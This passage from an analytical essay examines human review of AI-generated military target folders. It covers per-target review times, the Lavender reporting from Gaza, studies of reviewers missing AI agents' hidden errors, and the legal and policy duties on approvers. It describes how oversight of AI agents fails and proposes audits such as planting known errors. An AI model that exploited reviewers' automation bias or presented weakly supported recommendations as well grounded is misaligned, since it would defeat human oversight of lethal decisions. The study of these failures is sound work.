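| 20 | 38 minutes | 14 minutes |
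| 40 | 76 minutes | 29 minutes |

In nineteen minutes, an approver can read a four-page package and open a few of the reports it is based on. They probably can't also work out that an informant and a man on an intercepted call are the same person, unless they already suspect it.

The actual time could be shorter, because approvers also have to read the folders they reject. If they reject a quarter of all folders, ten approvers see about 507 a day and have 14 minutes for each. Targets also arrive in bursts. With ten officers on 12-hour shifts, five are on duty at any moment, and if half of the 380 strikes fall within four hours, they have about six minutes for each target.

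The review time could also be longer, because officers can review fixed targets before a war starts. According to CSIS, US forces worked from long-standing Central Command targets on the first day, so the 43 seconds in the table may not match any actual review. Shoker and Dorsey write that AI helped generate "roughly 1,000 targets per day" in Iran, but official strike totals match that rate only on the first day.

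Approvers can also divide their time unevenly. An officer with 38 targets in a shift could give four minutes each to 30 simple ones, such as radars in open desert, and have 75 minutes for each of the other eight. But someone has to sort the targets correctly, and sorting them with the outdated US databases might have put the Minab school among the simple ones.

The other remedy is to add approvers. Reviewing 380 targets a day for an hour each would take 32 approvers, and a command would probably have to delegate approval authority to lower-ranking officers to get that many. A force could also set a minimum review time and let that limit the number of strikes. Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) calls for realistic time standards for legal review but doesn't propose a number. With a 30-minute minimum, ten approvers could handle 240 targets a day, and a commander who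 wanted 380 would need six more.

### The 20-second reviews in Gaza

The best-known account of very short reviews is Abraham's (2024) *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza said that in the war's first weeks the army relied almost completely on Lavender, the system that produced the list of 37,000 suspected militants. According to Abraham, officers had sweeping approval to adopt its lists and did not have to check why it had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence.

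One of the officers said they normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing. Abraham reports this as one person's description of their own practice, though later accounts sometimes present it as a limit the army imposed. Common Dreams quotes a source from the same investigation, called B., who said a human had to verify the target for "just a few seconds".

The officers used the 20 seconds to check that the target was male, which matters more than how long the check took. This check can find a woman whom the system has marked by mistake, but it cannot identify a man who has no connection to Hamas, even if it lasts 20 minutes.

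The number of strikes does not explain such short reviews. The Israeli military said it had struck 11,000 targets in the first 23 days, or about 478 a day by Airwars's calculation. Ten reviewers each working 12 hours a day would have had 15 minutes for each target. Perhaps very few people reviewed the targets, or they reviewed far more names than the air force struck. They may also have seen no reason to take longer.

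The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In its April 2024 reply to the Guardian, it said it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. In a longer statement, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says three separate people are involved: an analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides on the strike. Neither statement gives a review time.

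On paper, this is distributed control. The IDF describes its rules and Abraham's sources describe what they did, so both could be partly right if officers ignored the rules in the first weeks. But the two accounts conflict directly on whether the rules then in force allowed officers to adopt Lavender's output without examining the intelligence. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the accounts at least partly consistent and raises the question of what happened after the machine produced its initial output, in particular whether anyone analysed and vetted it before passing the target to the team that handled the strike. The public still has no logs that would answer this.

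Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?* that the early claim about operators having only seconds was likely incorrect. Citing a December 2024 Washington Post article, they attribute the use of Lavender to the confidence levels Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If that is right, the most important human decision was choosing a confidence threshold, well before anyone looked at a name.

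### Reviewers who took as long as they liked

If time were the only problem, people without a deadline would find most errors. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested something close to this with 36 people who could program in Python. An AI coding agent wrote a short function for each task. Some functions were correct, some visibly failed a check, and others passed the check but broke a written requirement. The researchers told participants beforehand that the check covered only basic functionality. Participants could read the code, run it, question the agent and keep going until they were satisfied.

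Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Some of the extra time probably went into repairing a defect after finding it, so five more minutes would not necessarily have led them to fix the ones they missed.

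Advanced programmers resolved 57 per cent of the hidden defects and beginners 17 per cent, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. By analogy, an approver who has vetted targets might check an agent's work better than one who has mostly learned to operate the software.

An officer whose approval may kill a family has far more reason to be careful than the volunteers had with a coding task. But the volunteers could run the program and see what it did, while an approver cannot test a strike on the warehouse before ordering it. If 5 per cent of 380 folders a day contained a hidden error and approvers caught these errors at the volunteers' rate, they would stop seven or eight bad targets and approve eleven or twelve.

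Better displays may help less than designers hope. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 technology workers, of an agent that searches the web. In the first, participants asked the agent to compare the prices of an aquarium's annual passes and daily tickets. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six of those, the agent had estimated a child's price it could not find, and only three participants noticed.

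In the second study, participants judging finished answers recognised wrong ones 39 per cent of the time when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Part of the gap may come from the tasks, which differed between displays. Still, several people who accepted wrong answers said the agent's process had looked reasonable. In the warehouse case, the approver could question a line reading "assumed empty because few phones are active", but a neat diagram of the search might only reassure them.

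The third study tested a new interface based on the list. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The study had twelve participants, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

### Convincing evidence for a wrong answer

Doctors, like approvers, are trained professionals who judge cases from incomplete evidence, so they are a closer match than volunteers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions. They recorded an answer alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own.

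With the model's help, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones. This result supports the argument for giving approvers an agent. In 61 of the 171 cases where the physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician did not adopt the correct answer, so physicians were not simply deferring to the model.

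Physicians were more likely to give up a correct answer when the model's wrong answer seemed well supported. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the model's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supporting sources at random, so the cases may have differed in other ways. The result may still matter for targeting, because an agent's target folder is designed to present a recommendation with supporting evidence.

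The physicians had also written down their own view first, as suggested earlier for the vetting officer. That safeguard failed in 15 of those 23 cases, even though they had an independent view to compare with the machine's answer. An approver who knows the compound only through the agent's folder has no such view.

A randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, also supports this. Of 44 physicians with AI training, half saw error-free advice from a language model and half saw flawed advice. The first group scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic accuracy and the second 73.3 per cent; after adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Their training clearly did not fully protect them from flawed advice. Because the trial compares only flawed and error-free advice, it cannot show how the doctors would have done with none.

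### Soldiers and machine advice

Only a few experiments involve people with military training. The standard reference, a study Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published in 2024, used a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries. It found a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject tend to overrate their understanding of it. The participants did not get the advice they received from a language model.

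Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated participants aged 25 or under from the earlier sample. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

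In the easier trials with AI advice, where participants could check the answer against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. In the trials where the AI was wrong, the estimates after adjusting for background were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. This is the best direct evidence that future officers can resist bad machine advice. It does not prove that training caused the difference, because people were not randomly assigned to West Point and the cadets had also done better in the practice round.

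Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, and officers who base their trust on claims about testing need those claims to be true.

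Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected sound AI advice in 44 per cent of trials and the public in 45 per cent. The cadet figure is probably too high. The study counted participants as following advice only if they switched their answer, and the 516 cadet trials roughly match the total number of easy trials with AI advice. The 44 per cent therefore seems to include cadets who were right from the start and had no reason to switch.

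There is other evidence that military users reject machines. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, participants often questioned whether a robot adviser understood morality, and none mentioned following it blindly. People may defer more than they admit, however. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants trying to tell enemies from civilians in a simulation reversed their judgements when a robot disagreed at random.

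Reviewing an agent's folder is a different task from all of these. Identifying an aircraft from three visible features takes seconds, and the answer is in the picture. The mistakes in the warehouse folder came from documents and people the agent had left out. No published experiment appears to have given experienced targeting officers an agent's complete folder with hidden errors and measured how many they found.

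### Keeping approvers alert

Accurate agents could make this harder. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If an agent gets 2 per cent of folders wrong, an officer who reviews 38 a day will see fewer than one bad folder a day on average. After a week of sound folders, the officer may reasonably expect the next one to be sound too.

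Feedback may counter this. The volunteers in the coding study saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent. Everyone got the feedback, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Any effect of seeing a visible failure was short-lived. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

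*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. Suppose staff slip two flawed folders into each of an approver's shifts for 20 days. If the approver catches 16 of the 40, the estimated catch rate is 40 per cent, give or take 15 points. The software would have to block any strike on a planted target, and staff can plant only the kinds of error they have already thought of. A planted double-counted source, for example, would test for the error in the warehouse case but not for a school listed in the database as a naval base.

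The same paper suggests watching whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise. That would be easy to record and more useful than asking approvers how sure they are. In the coding study, confidence was nearly the same for caught and missed defects. Reviewers' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative. The sixteen people who caught one hidden defect and missed another rated their checking, on average, almost a point higher out of five on the task where they caught the defect.

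*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends that the reviewer should not benefit from approval. This is difficult in military practice because the approver is normally a commander, or a commander's delegate, with an objective to achieve. A second officer with no stake in the strike could do the review and leave the decision to the commander. None of these experiments tested a second reviewer or a compulsory delay, so the case for using either in targeting still rests on reasoning and on failures such as Belgrade and Minab.

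## What the law requires of planners and approvers

The law of armed conflict judges attackers mainly by the care they took beforehand, given what they could have known. An officer who approves a strike on the wrong building has therefore not necessarily broken the law. Whether an AI agent may do the intermediate work depends on who must take that care and whether software can do any part of it.

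### Article 57 of Additional Protocol I

The central rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". These people must take every feasible step to check that the target is a military objective and that the treaty does not otherwise prohibit attacking it. They must also take feasible precautions to limit civilian harm, and must not launch an attack if they expect that harm to be excessive.

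A separate clause requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The clause doesn't specify who must do this, so lawyers commonly read it as binding anyone able to stop the attack, including a pilot.

More than 170 states are parties to the treaty, including every NATO member except Turkey and the United States. Israel and Iran are not parties either. But the duty to verify targets also binds states outside the treaty as customary law, according to the most detailed recent study of that duty, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari 2026). The Pentagon's Law of War Manual tells attackers to review the accuracy and reliability of the information about a target.

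"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, taking into account humanitarian and military considerations. The treaty's negotiators rejected a draft that would have required attackers to *ensure* that they had correctly identified their targets. Attackers who make a mistake after proper checks therefore do not breach this duty, though they may if they skipped an easy check.

### One decision or the whole process

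Advocates of distributed control can point to the word "plan" and to the plural "those". Switzerland and Austria argued at the treaty conference that only senior commanders could realistically carry out these duties, but most states have since taken a wider view. The British manual places responsibility on anyone with any discretion in how to carry out the attack, from commanders-in-chief and their planning staff to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. This test plausibly covers the validation board, and perhaps a damage analyst whose advice settles the choice of bomb. In later work that Sari quotes, Ekelhof describes compliance with targeting law as "typically shared or distributed" among many people.

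Those who put more weight on the final judgement, such as Richard Moyes of Article 36, cite the same words. The treaty partly supports them, because the duty concerns "the objectives to be attacked" rather than a class of objects. Sari points out that knowing mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets does not show that the vehicle on the screen is a launcher and not a lorry.

Sari divides verification into four tasks and finds that NATO's targeting cycle spreads them over several stages. The last column applies the tasks to the fictional warehouse.

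| Task | Where NATO staff mainly do it | Question about the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Finding and developing the target | What do the informant, the phone call and the video show? |
| Assess its reliability | Quality control, or vetting | Are the informant and the caller the same man? |
| Classify the target legally | Validation, confirmed when the commander approves the list | Is the building, or part of it, a military objective? |
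| Confirm the particular target | Positive identification just before the attack | Is this the building that the staff validated? |

No single stage completes the whole duty. In a planned strike, the duty ends only with positive identification of the target, which may come after final approval. In a dynamic strike, a small team does all four tasks in quick succession.

The law therefore does not place control at a single decision. A commander cannot rely on an earlier validation alone, and under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, putting a target on an approved list does not discharge the duty. Nor can an approver's signature make up for a reliability check that nobody did. The law also does not set an amount of human control. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that the law of armed conflict does not explicitly require human control. It requires armed forces to comply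 with their existing obligations, whatever weapons or methods they use.

### Whether a planner may rely on an agent

When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it stated its understanding that commanders act on information from all sources reasonably available to them. Article 57 does not exclude computers as a source, so a planner may use an agent's output as evidence. The disagreement is over whether that output can replace the planner's own verification.

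According to Sari, the ICRC holds that machines may carry out technical tasks but people must determine whether an attack is lawful, including whether an object is a military objective. Sari considers this too absolute because a machine that compares sensor readings with a stored profile is already doing part of the verification, and the technical part is hard to separate from the legal one.

Sari's main argument concerns weapons that choose their own targets, which leave the people who launch them with no specific target to verify. If the law required people to make every legal assessment, no such weapon could ever be lawful, and neither the ICRC nor most states believe that. Sari concludes that Article 57 does not reserve any of the four tasks for humans. In some circumstances a machine could perform all of them, if it can verify targets to the standard the law requires and the military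 benefit outweighs any likely humanitarian harm.

But he adds that where people can feasibly do the checking themselves, and do it more reliably than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible requires them to take part, other things being equal.

Sari's conclusion is about autonomous weapons, which he distinguishes from decision-support systems, so it does not directly settle what an agent may do. His argument from impossibility is also unconvincing for target folders, because the warehouse exists before the strike and the approver can ask questions about it. The ICRC's rule would still allow the agent to be used, but a person would have to make the legal judgement. Sari and the ICRC are therefore closer on target folders than on autonomous weapons.

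His limit on delegation, however, is easy to apply here. In the warehouse case, the army has days to find out who was speaking on the phone and send a drone, so a planner who simply accepts the agent's count of two sources has probably not done everything feasible. The Danish manual calls for several types of information, preferably independent of each other, and one informant counted twice doesn't meet that standard. With the mobile launcher, waiting for a second analyst might mean losing the target, so relying on the agent is easier to defend, provided the army has tested how well the agent distinguishes launchers from lorries.

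The law is harder to apply when an armed force has created its own shortage of time. At 380 strikes a day, the available officers may be unable to spend an hour reviewing each target. Sari accepts that competing demands on scarce surveillance can limit what is feasible. But the committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign, including the Belgrade embassy strike, wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence. The legal scholar Kimberley Trapp has argued that states must build such capabilities in line with their resources. By that reasoning, an army could not dismiss its vetting officers and then claim that vetting was infeasible. Neither the committee nor Trapp was writing about agents, and no court appears to have ruled on the question.

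### What the approver still has to do

The approver decides upon the attack and so owes the duty personally, but need not repeat everyone else's work. In *The End of the Loop*, US Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli (2026) compares a person in control of an AI system to a conductor, who need not play every instrument. The comparison is fair as long as the approver has good reason to trust the work they rely on.

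With an agent, that means knowing which records it searched, how old they are, whether its sources are independent and how often it errs on this kind of target. If a vetting officer has checked these things, the approver can rely on that officer within reason. If nobody has, the approver must ask for the checks or do them.

A confidence score is a poor substitute for the judgement the law requires. States differ on how certain an attacker must be. Norway requires that the target be more likely than not to be lawful, and France and Spain require reasonable certainty. Britain gives the target the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial, while the United States requires an honest belief held in good faith. Sari thinks no fixed threshold can work, because the necessary certainty depends on the military advantage and the risk of hitting the wrong target. The warehouse agent reached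 its 91 per cent by counting one man twice, so the score is unreliable even though it might seem high enough to pass all of these tests.

An article on The Cove, the Australian Army website, proposes a more useful test. In its scenario, a commander has 90 seconds to decide on a strike that an ally's AI has recommended. The legal officer would first ask whether the evidence shows a lawful target "independent of the AI". If it doesn't, the approver has only the AI's recommendation to rely on. The article suggests this as one of several questions for units to try out, and it is not part of Australian doctrine.

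The duty to cancel an attack gives the caretaker's family little extra protection, because it applies only once a problem becomes apparent. The agent's package left the family out, so someone would first have to do the verification that would reveal them.

### DiNapoli's standard for the whole of targeting

DiNapoli makes a policy argument and does not claim that Article 57 already requires what he proposes. He wants the Pentagon to require meaningful human control over AI in target development, selection and engagement, and to stop using the phrase "human in the loop", which sets no threshold for what that human must understand or do. He defines control as generally meaningful if a human "maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes".

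People can exercise this control by designing and testing the system, operating it, or supervising it. If they do less of one, they need to do more of another. DiNapoli does not require that someone be able to intervene in every attack, because many defensive weapons already in service would not meet that requirement.

One of DiNapoli's examples is close to the work of a targeting agent. An intelligence analyst asks an AI platform for ten priority targets and writes the instructions carefully. DiNapoli considers her control over the list an illusion if the platform's developers do not understand how it produces its answers or have not tested it well enough.

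This is a form of distributed control that includes the people who build the software. Its weakness is that it lets more of one kind of involvement make up for less of another. Good testing might show that an agent is right about 95 per cent of warehouses, but it cannot show whether this informant is also the man on the phone. DiNapoli sets no minimum for the operator's involvement, though he rules out someone who presses the button by reflex.

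He also doubts that legal compliance is the main reason for human involvement, because AI may come to apply parts of the law better than people do. In a hypothetical case, an autonomous drone lawfully fires at enemy fighters on a street with some civilians nearby. A person might have waited one more block, when no civilians would have been nearby, even though the law did not require it.

### When no person made the intermediate decision

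Suppose an agent did the vetting for the warehouse strike, and the strike kills the caretaker's family. A prosecutor would probably look first at the approver. In the 2003 case of General Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough to convict someone of the war crime of attacking civilians, but negligence was not. An approver who believed a plausible folder would probably not be guilty. One who had been warned that the agent double-counts informants, and signed anyway, would be at greater risk of conviction.

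Command responsibility makes commanders answerable for subordinates' crimes that they knew about, or had enough information to recognise, and did not try to prevent or punish. The Cove treats this doctrine, set out in Articles 86 and 87 of the protocol, as the legal basis for accountability when AI recommends a strike. The doctrine fits badly when only an AI agent erred, because software cannot commit a crime. It applies more readily when subordinates misuse the software, so a general who learns that approvers are knowingly signing unreliable folders, and lets them continue, could be responsible for the resulting crimes.

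DiNapoli would trace responsibility to whoever controlled the part that failed. In his example, a commander sends a drone to strike a man in a blue hat, and it kills a civilian. If the description was too broad or wrong, the commander and the intelligence staff are mainly responsible. If the drone mistook yellow for blue, those who designed and tested it may be at fault. If it could never tell the two colours apart and nobody had told the commander, those who trained its operators may be to blame.

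This is a sensible way to investigate, but it assumes that the state had ensured meaningful control and, as DiNapoli acknowledges, it depends on good records. His account of the destroyer USS John S. McCain shows how the last person involved can be blamed. Ten sailors died when the ship collided with a tanker in 2017, and the Navy charged the captain with homicide. Safety investigators found that the design of the new steering system had made the crew's errors more likely, yet nobody responsible for developing or deploying it faced known consequences. An approver who signs an agent's folder could be blamed in the same way.

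After the Belgrade bombing, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, all of whom had made or missed particular decisions about that target. An army that used an agent could discipline the people who tested it, wrote its instructions or abolished the vetting post, but none of them would have made a decision about the warehouse itself.

State responsibility leaves a smaller gap. Under Article 91 of the protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. Nobody has to identify which officer or program made the error. States sometimes pay without accepting legal liability, as when the United States paid China $28 million for the damage to its Belgrade embassy and $4.5 million for the dead and injured. But if an army did everything feasible to verify the target and was still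 wrong, it has not breached its duty to verify, so the state may not be responsible for the mistake.

### What American, British and NATO policies cover

Policy could go further than the law, for instance by requiring a human vetting officer. None of the three main Western policies does this.

US Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, excludes systems that are not weapons. DiNapoli gives the example of three tools that the US Army tested in 2020. TITAN combined data from many sources, Prometheus recognised threats and generated their coordinates, and FIRESTORM matched targets with weapons. Together they covered much of the path to a strike, but the directive applied to none of them because none was a weapon. The Pentagon's general principles for AI do require staff to have an appropriate understanding of the systems they use, so DiNapoli goes slightly too far in saying that a target-nomination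 system of this kind would have no public rules in the United States.

President Trump's 90-day deadline for updating the directive passed in early September. Sari, who was consulting sources in August, cites the January 2023 text, and a later version could have a different scope.

JSP 936, a British Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI, and NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI both apply to military AI in general. The Cove compares their wording.

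| Policy | What it requires of people | Does it cover decision-support systems? | Does it name a targeting phase before final approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (January 2023) | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | No, only weapon systems | No; it regulates design and testing, and refers to targets an operator has selected without regulating how |
| UK JSP 936 (November 2024) | "Appropriate human oversight" | Yes, as part of AI in defence | No; its stages follow the life of the software |
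| NATO principles (2021, revised July 2024) | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility | Yes, as AI applications | No |

The American directive would not cover the agent that vetted the warehouse. The House defence bill might close part of that gap by extending the American rules to mission planning. The British and NATO policies would cover the agent, but neither makes clear whether a person has to redo the vetting.

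The Cove suggests a more specific approach for Australia, whose AI policy of March 2026 also lacks an operational standard. The defence department would publish a grid that sets a procedure for each combination of targeting phase, tempo and AI role, where the AI may support a decision, recommend one or also carry it out. For example, one cell would have to specify who checks an AI agent's target development when there are days to spare.

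### The Geneva talks

The expert group on autonomous weapons at the CCW talks adopted its final report on 4 September, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines the weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the text a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

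On 21 November, members of the CCW agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a stronger text.

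The negotiating text does not cover target development done by an AI agent. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, described a weapon system that can "identify, select, and engage a target", and Sari shows that the June 2026 version kept all three functions. An agent that only writes a target folder falls outside this definition because it does not engage a target. The June draft also excludes a system when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target. If an officer approves a warehouse as the target and a guided bomb flies to its coordinates, the bomb is therefore also outside the definition.

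Some delegations objected that a person who merely rubber-stamped a machine's choices could keep a weapon outside the definition. An explanation in a United Nations transcript of the talks may help them. It describes a "specific group of targets" as one that the personnel "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they have identified. A state could argue that an officer who signs a folder without reading it has not determined the targets. But the explanation was meant to distinguish a known group from a general class of targets, and it does not address rubber-stamping.

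The June draft would also require a human to assess legal obligations, and would bar states from transferring responsibility to machines. Both provisions apply only to weapons that meet the definition. Agents that prepare targets are more likely to come up in a separate UN forum on military uses of AI. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes that forum as a recent addition to the UN's discussions.
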